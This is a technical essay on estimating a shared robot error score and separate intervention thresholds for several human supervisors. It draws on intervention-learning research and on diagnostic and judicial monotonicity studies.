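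*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that, under a similar model of choice, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of each behaviour only up to an added constant. Comparisons therefore can't show where acceptable behaviour ends, since both clips in a pair may be fine or both terrible. The engineer still needs interventions to find the thresholds. Comparisons are also slow to collect. Zhu and colleagues used between 800 and 2,200 pairs for each driving task when they tested this kind of learning. At a minute per pair, 1,000 pairs would take about 17 hours.

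Finally, the engineer can vary how much effort it takes to step in. Each supervisor watches the same clips twice, once with a single button and once with a form to fill in after every stop. If C's threshold is one point higher with the form, effort can account for at least that one point of C's threshold. People do adjust their thresholds this way. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the criterion as flexible and responsive to the payoffs of being right or wrong.

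However, C's threshold may seem higher with the form either because the form moved C's criterion or because it made C look less closely and so see passes as milder. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* notes that a reward which moves the criterion has the same effect on responses as an opposite shift in the evidence. The test also doubles the viewing time and does not remove the effects of delay and trust from the threshold. It would be unsafe on a live robot because it works by making the robot harder to stop.

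A hospital that can collect only some of these data should start with the codes and the shared clips, because it cannot reconstruct either from an old log. Comparisons should come next if the supervisors might disagree about which passes are worse. Varying the effort matters mainly when the engineer needs to know why two thresholds differ.

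## Estimating one shared objective and a separate tolerance for each supervisor

With the supervisors' codes in the log and a set of clips that all of them have watched, the hospital can train its robot on a single error score and give A, B and C separate thresholds. The methods for doing this differ in how much they assume about how people decide to step in. The method that assumes the least needs only the order of the supervisors' thresholds. Others estimate each threshold's value, which lets an engineer use more of the log but adds assumptions that may be wrong.

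### Ranking passes by who stopped them

Suppose that C stops one pass and B allows another. C's pass scored above 8 and B's scored 5 or lower, so C's was worse. The engineer can draw this conclusion without knowing either number, because C's threshold is higher than B's. But if A stops one pass and C allows another, A's pass scored above 3 and C's scored 8 or lower, and either could be the worse one. The possible pairs are:

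| | A allowed the other pass | B allowed the other pass | C allowed the other pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped this pass | This one is worse | Unknown | Unknown |
| B stopped this pass | This one is worse | This one is worse | Unknown |
| C stopped this pass | This one is worse | This one is worse | This one is worse |

Learning from Delayed Interventions, a method by Zhu and colleagues, ranks a stopped stretch of behaviour as worse than an unstopped one only if the stopped stretch had an equal or higher threshold.

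The rule leaves out many pairs because strict supervisors do most of the stopping and lenient ones do most of the allowing. If each supervisor watches 1,000 passes, of which 20% score above 3, 10% above 5 and 2% above 8, the rule can rank only about 45% of the pairs. But the missing pairs would not have helped much. Suppose that s is 1 and two passes, scoring 4 and 6, are randomly assigned to two supervisors, one each. The stopped pass is the milder one 45% of the time when A stops one and C allows the other, compared with less than 0.1% of the time when C stops one and B allows the other.

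To turn the rankings into an error score, Zhu and colleagues train a neural network that gives every moment a cost. If K₁ and K₂ are the total costs of two stretches, the network's probability that the first is worse is

P(first is worse) = e^K₁ / (e^K₁ + e^K₂)

When the rule ranks the first stretch as worse, the training penalty is −ln P. If the first stretch has a total cost of 3 and the second has a total cost of 1, P is 88% and the penalty is 0.13. If the costs are swapped, P is 12% and the penalty is 2.13. Training to reduce the penalty therefore raises the first stretch's cost relative to the second's.

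A second penalty sets the scale of the costs. Zhu and colleagues take one of the expert's actions, add a random error, and train the network to give the altered action a cost equal to the size of the error. Without this penalty, when they trained the network on the rankings alone, 99% of test runs on a simulated motorway failed. Once the network is trained, the policy learns to choose low-cost actions everywhere and to copy the expert wherever the expert took over.

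The method does not estimate thresholds but takes them as given. In the driving experiments, they came from the expert, who graded each intervention on four levels:

- **Level 1:** the agent had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
- **Level 2:** the agent had made a serious mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
- **Level 3:** the run would have ended without immediate help.
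- **Level 4:** the agent had already crashed, or the expert took over too late to save the run.

On the motorway, 34% of the method's test runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for Expert Intervention Learning. When noisy labels replaced the expert's own grades, the rate was 58%, still well below the other methods.

Of the three driving tasks, the method did best on the motorway. At a roundabout, 24% of its runs failed, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger. At an intersection the rates were 40% and 45%, a small difference given standard deviations of about four points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the method did so well on the motorway partly because it had more than 2,200 interventions to learn from.

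They also tested how much delay matters by training HG-DAgger on equally large sets of expert data with low, average and high delay. The task used a simulated humanoid body that is too difficult for people to control, so a program decided when to intervene. The average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay, and runs ended early about three times as often with high delay as with low.

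The most useful time to take over is probably soon after the robot goes wrong. In the humanoid test, even prompt takeovers came after an error. In the drawer task of Zhao and colleagues, the expert took over at fixed times, so an immediate takeover came before the robot had done anything wrong. This difference may explain why the robot learned more from late takeovers than from immediate ones in the drawer task, which seems to conflict with the humanoid result.

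All these experiments are about delay. Zhu and colleagues did not study a panel of people with different tolerances, so applying their method to A, B and C extends it. The ranking rule still applies because it depends only on which threshold is higher, but the four-level grades are harder to reuse because A might call a mistake serious that C would call minor. The engineer should instead use the shared clips to order the thresholds, and recheck the order when the robot improves, because thresholds may shift. Zhu and colleagues expect experts to step in later as they come to trust a better robot, but people supervising the shape-sorting arm stepped in sooner when it was more competent.

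*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a related approach for learning from several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator adds linear constraints that narrow the set of possible rewards or leave it unchanged. The hospital could apply similar constraints to replayed clips. If A and B stop a clip and C allows it, the clip's score lies between B's threshold and C's. But with strict constraints, a single careless decision could rule out the true score, whereas a penalty like −ln P allows for some mistakes.

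### Finding the level at which one person steps in

A ranking cannot show how much error supervisor C accepts. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee et al., 2018) estimates a tolerance level for each supervisor from the places where that person takes over.

The method starts from a standard calculation in robot safety. For a vehicle in situation x, the value V(x) is the smallest clearance it would have from any obstacle if it steered as well as possible. When V(x) is negative, the vehicle may be unable to avoid the obstacle. Higher values are safer, the opposite of the hospital's error score.

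Supervisors cannot do this calculation exactly, and they may be wrong about how sharply the vehicle can turn. Someone who thinks it turns slowly will see danger earlier. McPherson and colleagues therefore computed V for a range of turning speeds. They assume that a person steps in when V falls to a level μ, give or take a random error with standard deviation σ. If the person took over in situations x₁ to x_p, the likelihood is the product over all p takeovers of

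1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(V(x_k) − μ)² / (2σ²))

The likelihood is largest when μ is the average value at the takeovers and σ² is the average squared distance from μ. The computer repeats the calculation for every turning speed and keeps the one with the highest likelihood, which is the one that puts the takeovers closest to a single level. Suppose three takeovers have values of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 under one turning speed, and 0.3, 1.0 and 1.7 under another. Both sets average 1.0, but the first turning speed fits the person's behaviour better because its values are closer together.

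One weakness is that a version of V that hardly varies anywhere would also give all the takeovers similar values, without explaining anything. McPherson and colleagues reduce this risk by considering only versions of V that follow from a plausible turning speed.

In their experiment, 12 people first drove a simulated vehicle to get used to it. They then watched vehicles heading for an obstacle and chose when to intervene. The analysis covers 440 of these interventions by 11 of the participants, about 40 per person. Finally, each participant supervised teams of vehicles that failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time. Participants could remove an obstacle to prevent a crash, but they lost half as many points for doing so as they would have lost for the crash.

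McPherson and colleagues counted how often people removed an obstacle that the vehicles had already detected and would have avoided. They also predicted these needless interventions from the 440 earlier ones:

| How the vehicles avoided obstacles | Needless interventions per trial | Predicted, relative to the first row | Observed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning at the last safe moment | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
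| Turning at the participant's own level | 7.31 | 55% | 58% |
| Treating obstacles as twice their size | 4.68 | 29% | 37% |

The reduction from the first row to the second was significant (p = 0.03), so a person's interventions can help predict when that person will step in again. The case for tailoring the vehicles to each person is weaker, because keeping the vehicles far from every obstacle reduced needless interventions at least as much and required no data from the participants. That approach makes routes longer, but participants did not significantly prefer the tailored vehicles or trust them significantly more than those that turned at the last safe moment. With 11 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit in preference or trust.

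The tailored vehicles turned at the participant's average level, by which point about half of that person's interventions would already have happened. McPherson and colleagues calculate that turning two standard deviations earlier would avoid over 97% of them. In the hospital, B will still stop half of the robot's passes if the robot keeps them just at 5. If s is 1, the robot would have to keep them at 3 for B to stop only about 2%.

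The method requires the score at the moment of the takeover. If the engineer scores whole passes instead, the ones B stops might score 6, 7 and 9. Their average of 7.3 is well above B's threshold, so the engineer must also use the passes B allowed to correct for this.

McPherson and colleagues also fit each person separately, including the person's beliefs about the vehicle, so they get a separate estimate of what each supervisor considers dangerous. The same takeover can result from a wide margin or a low opinion of the vehicle's steering. A similar problem arises in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024), which uses a model in which drivers gather evidence of trouble until it reaches a personal threshold. In the fitted model, faster gathering tended to go with a higher threshold. A driver who gathers one unit every tenth of a second and acts at 40 units takes over after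 four seconds, and so does one who gathers two units every tenth of a second and acts at 80.

### One score for everyone and a threshold for each person

An engineer who wants a shared objective can require all supervisors to use the same error scores. Let y_ij be 1 if supervisor i stepped in on pass j and 0 if not. The model is

P(y_ij = 1) = Φ((x_j − t_i) / s_i)

Each pass j has a score x_j that is the same for all supervisors, while each supervisor i has their own threshold t_i and noise s_i. Each supervisor has a separate value in place of the single constant c in Korkmaz and Bıyık's MILE. The likelihood of the whole log is the product of one factor for each pass that each supervisor watched. That factor is P if the supervisor stepped in and 1 − P if not.

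Suppose all three supervisors watch a clip that scores 6, and A and B stop it but C does not. With thresholds of 3, 5 and 8 and s = 1, the likelihood of these decisions is 0.999 × 0.84 × 0.98, or 82%. A model with one threshold and one noise level for all three supervisors must give them the same probability p of stopping the clip, so the likelihood is p²(1 − p), which cannot exceed 15%. Fitting the model means searching for the scores, thresholds and noise levels that make the logged decisions as likely as possible.

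If only one supervisor saw each pass, the engineer cannot estimate a separate score for every pass. A neural network can instead compute the score from sensor data, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the patient. A ward pass that supervisor A stopped then helps to estimate the score of a similar pass that supervisor C allowed.

Recent work on learning rewards from several people uses models of the same form, though mostly with comparisons or ratings instead of interventions. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, learn one reward r for each item, together with a reliability β for each worker, from records of which of two items the worker preferred:

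P(worker prefers item 1 to item 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

A β of 1 describes a good worker, 0 describes one who answers at random, and a negative value describes one who tends to choose the worse item. Their algorithm alternates between improving the reliabilities and improving the rewards, holding the other fixed each time. After each round it resets the average and spread of the rewards, because the data don't determine them. The likelihood rises at every round, but the algorithm may settle on a solution that isn't the best overall.

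This model has no threshold, but the hospital could fit its side-by-side comparisons and interventions together by multiplying their likelihoods, because both depend on the same scores.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) also assumes one shared reward, but it predicts each teacher's reliability from information about that teacher. This could help when a new supervisor has no record yet, if the available information about supervisors predicts how consistent they are.

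### Does each supervisor need a separate noise level?

People differ in how consistent they are. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two robot operators 100 videos of failed attempts, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second from one viewing to another. The second operator was less consistent, with 13% of marks differing by more than 3.3 seconds.

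But estimating another number for each person requires more data. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* (Rouder and Mehrvarz, 2026) uses nearly the same formula to measure how strong a stimulus people need in order to perceive it. Rouder and Mehrvarz give each person a threshold but keep one noise level for everyone, because short experiments rarely provide enough data to estimate both for each person. In a simulation with 50 people and 30 usable trials each, even the shared noise level was too hard to estimate because the trials had concentrated on stimuli of similar strength, so they had to fix it in advance. They note that several well-spaced strengths, or over 100 people, would have solved the problem.

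In *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of interoceptive psychophysics*, Courtin, Ehmsen and colleagues (2026) studied how accurately people sense their heartbeat and breathing. For each person, they estimated a threshold, a noise level and a lapse rate, which accounts for answers given without paying attention. In one set of simulations, with 50 people and 80 trials per person, they discarded 8 to 19 of every 100 fits, mostly because the computation had not settled on a reliable answer.

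The lapse rate is useful for supervisors, who sometimes look away. If s is 1, the chance that B knowingly allows a pass at 9 is about 1 in 30,000. A single such pass in the log could therefore make B look far more lenient or erratic than B is. If B looks away for a share λ of passes, the model becomes

P(step in) = (1 − λ) × Φ((x − t) / s)

If λ is 5%, B has about a 5% chance of allowing the pass at 9, so B's threshold can stay at 5. If the log shows whether the camera view was open, an engineer can leave out the passes that nobody watched and may not need λ.

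The hospital can reasonably start with one noise level for all supervisors. The engineer can then add separate noise levels if some supervisors are clearly less consistent than others on the repeated clips.

### What happens to a supervisor with few interventions

If C watches 20 passes that score 6 and stops none of them, C's threshold can't be estimated from C's data alone. The likelihood keeps rising as the threshold rises, so the best estimate is infinite. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports a similar problem with two participants, to whom a stable model could not be fitted because each made the same choice in every trial.

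A hierarchical model avoids this by assuming that the supervisors' thresholds themselves follow a bell curve, with a group mean m and a standard deviation τ:

t_i ~ Normal(m, τ²)

The likelihood now contains an extra factor for each person, which is small when that person's threshold is far from the group mean. Suppose that m is 5, τ is 2 and s is 1. Before C has watched anything, the best guess for C's threshold is 5. After C watches two passes at 6 without stopping either, the estimate rises to about 7.4. After 20 such passes it is about 8.6, with a 95% interval from roughly 7 to 11, which is entirely above the group mean but too wide to show how lenient C is.

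When a person's own data do give an estimate, the hierarchical estimate is approximately a weighted average:

estimate = w × (person's own estimate) + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ² / (τ² + V)

V is the squared standard error of the person's own estimate. Statisticians call the pull towards the mean shrinkage. If C's own data point to a threshold of 8, the result depends on how precise those data are:

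| Standard error of C's own estimate | Weight on C's own data | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 7.8 |
| 1 | 80% | 7.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 20% | 5.6 |

*Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) describes the two extremes of τ. If τ is close to zero, everyone gets nearly the same threshold, as if the data were pooled, while a very large τ makes each person's estimate depend almost entirely on that person's own record.

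Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average because extreme results in small samples are often partly luck. In Rouder and Mehrvarz's simulation with 30 trials per person, it reduced the typical error from 4.96 to 4.12 milliseconds. An individual's estimate can still be wrong, because shrinkage makes lenient supervisors with short records look stricter than they are and strict ones look more lenient.

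A supervisor who rarely intervenes can still provide plenty of data. If C has watched 1,000 passes, including many between 5 and 8, and stopped only a handful, C's leniency is well established and the model will shrink the estimate very little. Estimates are less certain for supervisors who have seen few passes near their own thresholds.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) compared pooled, separate and shrunken estimates using ratings from 1,394 people, who had scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Raj fitted straight lines to predict these ratings from the scores of one shared reward model. A line's height reflects how generously a person scores in general, and its slope reflects how far the person spreads the scores out. Compared with one line for everybody, a separate line for each person reduced the typical error on unseen ratings by 7.0%, and shrinking the separate lines towards the group reduced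 it by 8.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing for differences between people, but the shrunken lines still beat the separate ones for 77% of people.

Raj also tested whether six facts about the raters, including age, education and region, could replace individual records. Only gender was reliably linked to the fitted lines, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in their height. In a hospital, job titles or years of experience may likewise be poor substitutes for supervisors' codes.

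Raj's method adjusts the output of a reward model that has already learned from everyone's pooled preferences. Each personal adjustment is an increasing linear function, so it cannot change which of two responses scores higher, and the accuracy of the predicted preferences was 68.34% with or without the adjustments. This limitation matters more for interventions than for ratings. Suppose the hospital trains an error score on pooled interventions, and the scores come out in the wrong order because A watched the mild passes and C watched the bad ones. Adding a threshold for each supervisor afterwards will not correct the order, so the engineer has to estimate the scores and the thresholds together.

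The bell curve is a further assumption, and data from three supervisors can hardly test it. Even if it is correct, a 95% interval for τ based on three known thresholds would run from about half to more than six times the observed standard deviation. The engineer therefore has to choose a plausible τ, perhaps from a larger team elsewhere, and check whether the conclusions hold for other values.

A larger team may include someone who does not fit on the curve. In *VetScore* (2026), annotators judged how much harm claims about animal health could do, and a similar model gave each annotator a separate set of thresholds. The thresholds differed substantially, and one annotator was an outlier who agreed less with several of the others. Shrinkage would pull such an annotator's thresholds towards the group's, but the low agreement might mean that they rank the claims differently.

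When a new supervisor, D, joins the team, the hospital could keep the scores of its shared clips and estimate only D's threshold. Sachdeva and Boudol took a similar approach when they fixed the hatefulness scores of online comments at the values human raters had established, then placed nine language models on the same scale. If s is 1, forty clips spread evenly from 0 to 10 would be enough to estimate D's threshold to within about 0.7 points either way.

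### Adjusting for how each person corrects

The discussion so far covers only differences in when supervisors step in, but they also differ in how they steer afterwards. *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) learns to translate each person's corrections into better ones. It describes a person's style with an embedding, a short list of numbers that a neural network learns from data.

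The training data came from 76 people who watched recorded drives in a simulator and turned a steering wheel to show how they would correct the car. A planning program worked out the best steering for the same drives. The network takes a person's embedding and their steering just before and after each moment, and predicts how far their steering is from the best steering. For a new person, the network stays fixed and only the embedding changes until the predictions fit.

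Another 42 people then completed the same recorded drives. The network's adjustments brought their steering 37.6% closer to the best steering. The embeddings correlated with whether people turned the wheel too far or too little and whether they reacted early or late, at just under 0.5 in absolute value.

Each of the 42 people also used three methods to teach a simulated car to drive to an orange ball. With MIND MELD, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as when it only imitated demonstrations. The advantage over DAgger was larger for people who tended to react late, though this tendency explained only about 13% of the variation in the advantage.

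This is good evidence that people have consistent ways of correcting and that a network can compensate for them. It does not address tolerance, because participants steered continuously while the car drove and never decided whether to step in. The "late" reactions in the embedding are delays in turning the wheel. Schrum and colleagues write that HG-DAgger and Expert Intervention Learning deal with when people give feedback, while MIND MELD deals with how, and they suggest combining the approaches.

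In the hospital, the method could learn that C brakes too hard after taking over and substitute a gentler manoeuvre. The engineer could not use it to learn what it means when C does not intervene in a pass. An engineer could add the decision to step in to the network's task, but training also requires the right answer for every recorded drive. A planner can compute the best steering around a patient, but it cannot compute the right amount of error to tolerate, and neither can any other calculation.

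The method also assumes that a person's style stays the same. Schrum and colleagues expect it to change over longer periods, and their participants were mostly students with an average age of about 22. A hospital would probably need to repeat the calibration periodically, particularly after a major change to the robot.

### Choosing a method

For three supervisors who have each judged the forty shared clips, the hierarchical model is the best choice. It provides an error score and an estimate of each person's threshold, which the hospital will need to decide how strict the robot should be. Shrinkage will make almost no difference here. With a standard error of about 0.4, m at 5 and τ at 2, C's estimate would move only from 8 to about 7.9, and fitting each person's threshold separately to the same scores would work nearly as well. Shrinkage becomes useful when a hospital has dozens of supervisors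 and some have watched only a few passes.

The ranking method suits a hospital that knows which supervisors are stricter but doubts their numerical thresholds, for instance because the thresholds have drifted or the supervisors' errors do not follow a bell curve. The method still produces a usable error score, but the engineer must set the score's scale another way, as Zhu and colleagues did with altered expert actions.

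McPherson and colleagues' method suits cases where one person supervises a machine whose danger an engineer can calculate, such as a vehicle approaching an obstacle. Each takeover then directly reveals the person's limit, and a few dozen may be enough. MIND MELD is worth the effort only if many people will teach the robot and their corrections are poor, because training its network requires participants and drives with known answers. MIND MELD does not account for timing, so the engineer can use it alongside any of the other methods.

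None of these methods works as intended unless the log identifies the supervisors. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups and learns different preferences for each group and hard limits that all the experts share. This could suit people who weigh speed and distance differently but agree on what the robot must never do. However, it learns from demonstrations, and a single "stopped" or "not stopped" gives much less information than a demonstration about which group a supervisor belongs to.

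Zhang and colleagues' GAINS learns from inconsistent interventions as they are. It estimates the whole range of an action's possible outcomes, rather than the average future reward that RLIF estimates, and the robot chooses the action whose worst outcomes are least bad. Robots trained with GAINS succeeded 22% more often than those trained with RLIF. In a mixed team, the worst outcomes would often be those in which A was watching, so the robot would probably lean towards A's standard without the hospital having chosen it.

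## Checking that supervisors differ in tolerance and not in judgement

Every model with a shared error score, including the ranking method of Zhu and colleagues, assumes that supervisors rank behaviour in the same order and differ only in how much error they tolerate before stepping in. If A and C disagree about which passes are worse, the model will still produce a score and two thresholds, and its output may look normal. An engineer therefore has to test the assumption separately.

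### Counting reversals

If the assumption holds, A stops everything that C stops, apart from noise, because any pass bad enough for C is bad enough for A. A pass that C stops and A allows is a reversal. Some reversals happen by chance. Suppose that s is 2 and that A and C each watch a recording of a pass that scores 6. C stops it with probability 0.159 and A allows it with probability 0.067. If their errors are independent, the probability of a reversal is

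0.159 × 0.067 ≈ 0.0106, or about 1 pass in 94

If the model holds, the engineer should expect about two reversals in 200 shared passes at this score. Six or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, and twenty practically never, so twenty reversals would not fit the model.

The engineer can run this test without knowing the scores. A reversal is most likely on a pass halfway between the two thresholds, so if g is the distance between the thresholds in noise units,

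P(reversal) ≤ [Φ(−g/2)]²

| Pair | Distance in noise units | Most reversals to expect in 200 shared passes |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2.5 | 2 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 10 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 19 |

Twenty reversals between A and B would not be surprising, because their thresholds are close together. The test is most informative when applied to the strictest and most lenient supervisors.

The noise level should come from clips that each supervisor watched twice. If the engineer takes it from the fitted model instead, he or she may mistake a real disagreement for noise. With s at 4, for instance, A and C would be only 1.25 noise units apart, and 14 reversals in 200 would seem normal.

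Lapses of attention also cause reversals, mostly on the worst passes. If A looks away 5% of the time, 200 passes at 9 will produce about seven reversals instead of almost none. The engineer can rule out most lapses and other accidents by showing A and C the reversed clips again. If the 20 reversals happened by chance, a second showing would probably produce none. If C again stops most of the clips and A allows them, they disagree about those passes.

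### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Doctors who diagnose at different rates may have different thresholds or different skill. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) separates the two for radiologists looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays in US veterans' hospitals. The hospitals assigned X-rays to radiologists almost at random, so different radiologists saw comparable patients. The paper counts a case as missed if the radiologist read the X-ray as clear and the patient was diagnosed with pneumonia soon afterwards.

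If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Suppose one radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 80 of 1,000 patients and misses 20 cases. A second, equally skilled but with a lower threshold, diagnoses the same 80 and 20 more. Each extra patient who has pneumonia reduces the misses by one, and the others leave them unchanged, so the second radiologist misses between 0 and 20 cases.

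Chan and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more. In their model, differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Less skilled radiologists may diagnose more often because they have trouble telling which patients have the condition and, in the model, radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm.

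The same could happen in the hospital corridor. Suppose two supervisors both want to stop 90% of passes that score 8. To do so, each needs a threshold of 8 − 1.28s. A supervisor with a clear view (s = 1) can wait until 6.7, but one with a poor view (s = 3) has to step in at 4.2. The second supervisor looks much stricter, although both have the same aim.

*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* uses signal detection theory and reports a similar pattern among six examiners of salivary-gland tumours. Sensitivity ranged from 0.83 to 2.52, and the two examiners with the lowest sensitivity were the only ones with a negative criterion, meaning they were the most inclined to call a tumour malignant. Six people are too few to establish a general link between sensitivity and criterion, and the criterion estimates alone do not show why these two called malignancy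 so readily.

Training does not guarantee a shared ranking either. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* found that radiologists perceived medical images more idiosyncratically than untrained observers did.

### Judges who vote on the same case

Economists often measure the effects of a prison sentence by comparing defendants randomly assigned to strict and lenient judges. They usually assume "monotonicity", which means that a judge who is stricter overall is at least as strict in every case. The assumption that supervisors differ only in tolerance is the same, except that it allows for noise.

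Sigstad (2026), in *Monotonicity among Judges*, tested it on panels, where several judges vote on the same case and reversals are directly visible. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) gives the example of a judge who is tough on drug offences but lenient towards white-collar crime. Among cases in which the judges disagreed, the results were:

| | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
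|---|---|---|---|
| Judges on the panel | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Cases with at least one reversal | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| Cases in which the strictest and most lenient judges reversed | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Cases that broke the order on average | 11% | 9% | 4% |

The percentages in the second row are weaker evidence against the assumption than they appear. A panel of nine contains 36 pairs of judges, which gives it many chances for a reversal, and Sigstad counts every reversal, including any that came from noise. The hospital's three supervisors share one ranking by construction, yet if all of them watched passes at 6 with s at 2, about 11% of their disagreements would contain a reversal. Judges at opposite ends of the panel seldom reversed, which suggests that many reversals came from judges of similar strictness.

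The last row uses a weaker condition, that the judges who vote for the prosecution are stricter on average than those who do not. If B alone stops a pass, A and B have reversed, but the condition still holds because B's threshold is 5 and those of A and C average 5.5. The weaker condition is enough for most of the economists' purposes, and Sigstad finds that the resulting bias is small. But the condition may not hold everywhere. Mungan (2026), in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, proves that judges who reason by Bayes' rule violate it if their signals are symmetric and they start without strong presumptions.

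Sigstad's most useful result for engineers comes from running the usual tests as if each case had only one judge, with the case identifiers removed and every vote treated as a separate case. One test checks whether judges who are strict in most types of crime are also strict in the remaining type. They were, for drug, property, violent and economic crimes. Another test compares judges of neighbouring strictness within each type of case. For the nine US justices who sat together most often, 13 of 40 differences had the wrong sign, but only one was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

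Sigstad also applied the formal test that Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie used on pretrial detention in New York in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (2023). One version of the test rejected its assumptions in both courts, but that version needs a further condition that cannot hold there. The version without this condition detected no violation. A hospital whose log has one supervisor per pass would be in the same position, and detecting no violation in such a log would be weak evidence that A and C agree.

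Equal rates can hide disagreement too. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, estimates that Canadian refugee judges who approve the same share of claimants disagree on 13% of claimants. Norris checked the first judge's decisions against those of a second judge who saw the case later. Judges who were more consistent by this measure also tended to have a better reputation for ability among lawyers, so some of the disagreement probably reflects differences in skill.

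### What carries over to interventions

A hospital can copy the judges' design by showing several supervisors the same clips, but the supervisors should watch them separately. Based on how often judges in São Paulo voted for the prosecution when they voted first, two judges should disagree in at least 7% of cases, but judges on the same panel disagreed in only 0.6%. A judge was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the prosecution when a colleague's rate of doing so was 10 points higher. Supervisors in one room would probably influence each other too, and the reversals would disappear even if their private judgement hadn't changed.

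The engineer should also use clips other than the one under test to decide which supervisor is stricter. Otherwise the supervisor who happens to stop more clips in the sample will count as the stricter one, and the number of reversals will be slightly too low. This matters only for supervisors with similar thresholds. When Sigstad left out the case under test, the share of cases with a reversal rose from 35% to 36% in São Paulo and from 49% to 55% in the Brazilian Superior Court, where there were only 76 cases.

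The radiologists' design is harder to copy because it needs an outcome that does not depend on anyone's threshold. The hospital could count how many times the robot touched someone during a pass that the supervisor allowed. If supervisors watch comparable passes, and those who stop more of them also let more contacts happen, then the supervisors differ in skill. But contacts are rare, so this could take years of logs. Near-contacts are more common, and an engineer could define them by the distance that the robot's sensors measure.

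A judge must vote on every case and a radiologist must report on every X-ray, but a supervisor who does nothing may have approved of the pass or missed it. Supervisors also choose when to intervene, which the reversal test does not account for. If A stops a pass after two seconds and C after six, both decisions count as stops.

Two robot studies offer some indirect support for a shared ranking. In their tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues found no sign that the gap between novices and experts varied from tunnel to tunnel (p = 0.88). A difference in thresholds alone could produce this result, but with five experts they could easily have missed a real variation. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that progress was lower before takeovers for all eight participants on all three tasks. People therefore seem to respond to the same broad signal, though they could still disagree about which of two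 stalled robots is doing worse.

### Four further checks

Leaving out one supervisor tests the learned score directly, whereas the reversal test compares two people at a time and gives little evidence of the score's quality. The engineer fits the scores to everyone else's decisions, uses 10 of D's decisions on shared clips to estimate D's threshold, and predicts D's decisions on 30 other clips. Suppose the clips are spread evenly from 0 to 10, s is 2 and D's threshold is near the middle. An accurate shared score should predict about 25 of the 30 decisions correctly, while guessing would get 15. The check fails if the score predicts 20 or fewer correctly, or if it does no better than predictions based only on D's overall rate of stopping. The test is worth repeating with only the clips that the other supervisors disagree about, since the rest are too easy to predict.

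Another check is to train one score on the strict supervisors' records and another on the tolerant supervisors' records, then see whether both rank new passes in the same order. They will never agree perfectly, so the engineer needs a baseline, such as the agreement between scores trained on two random halves of A's log. The check fails if A's and C's scores agree clearly less than the scores from the two halves do. The comparison should cover passes that both supervisors sometimes stop and sometimes allow. A stops over 99% of passes at 8 and at 10, so A's log gives little basis for ranking them, and a disagreement there would not be evidence that the supervisors' judgement differs. The engineer should compare individual passes as well as averages for each ward, since the judges' averages agreed across types of crime even though their votes often reversed.

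The test that varies the effort of stepping in, with a button and then a form, can also show whether only the thresholds move. If the form raises B's threshold from 5 to 6, B's rates should change as follows:

| Score of the pass | With a button | With a form | Change in noise units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 16% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 69% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 98% | 93% | 0.5 |

The check fails if the change in noise units depends on the kind of pass, for instance if B now stops very few passes at the loading dock but carries on as before on the wards. With 100 passes of each kind under each condition, a difference between kinds of more than about half a noise unit is unlikely to be chance. Changing the stakes works the same way, provided the engineer changes the consequences of a needless stop and not the harm a bad pass would do, which belongs in the score.

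A failure here can also mean that the score omits something. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had 41 seated people press a button to stop a humanoid robot walking towards them. When the robot held its arms 45 cm in front of its body, people stopped it 31–36 cm further away than when its arms were down. Its hands therefore came 9–14 cm closer to them than its body had with its arms down, but an engineer who measured only the distance to the body would think that people had become stricter. The engineer should add the position of the arms to the score before concluding anything about people's judgement.

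The most direct check is to compare the learned ranking with the supervisors' side-by-side choices. For passes that score 6 and 4, with s at 2, supervisors should judge the first one worse in about 38 of 50 comparisons. The check fails if they do so in only 25, or if they consistently prefer the pass with the higher score. If the supervisors agree with one another but not with the score, the score is wrong, but if they disagree with one another, there may be no shared ranking to learn.

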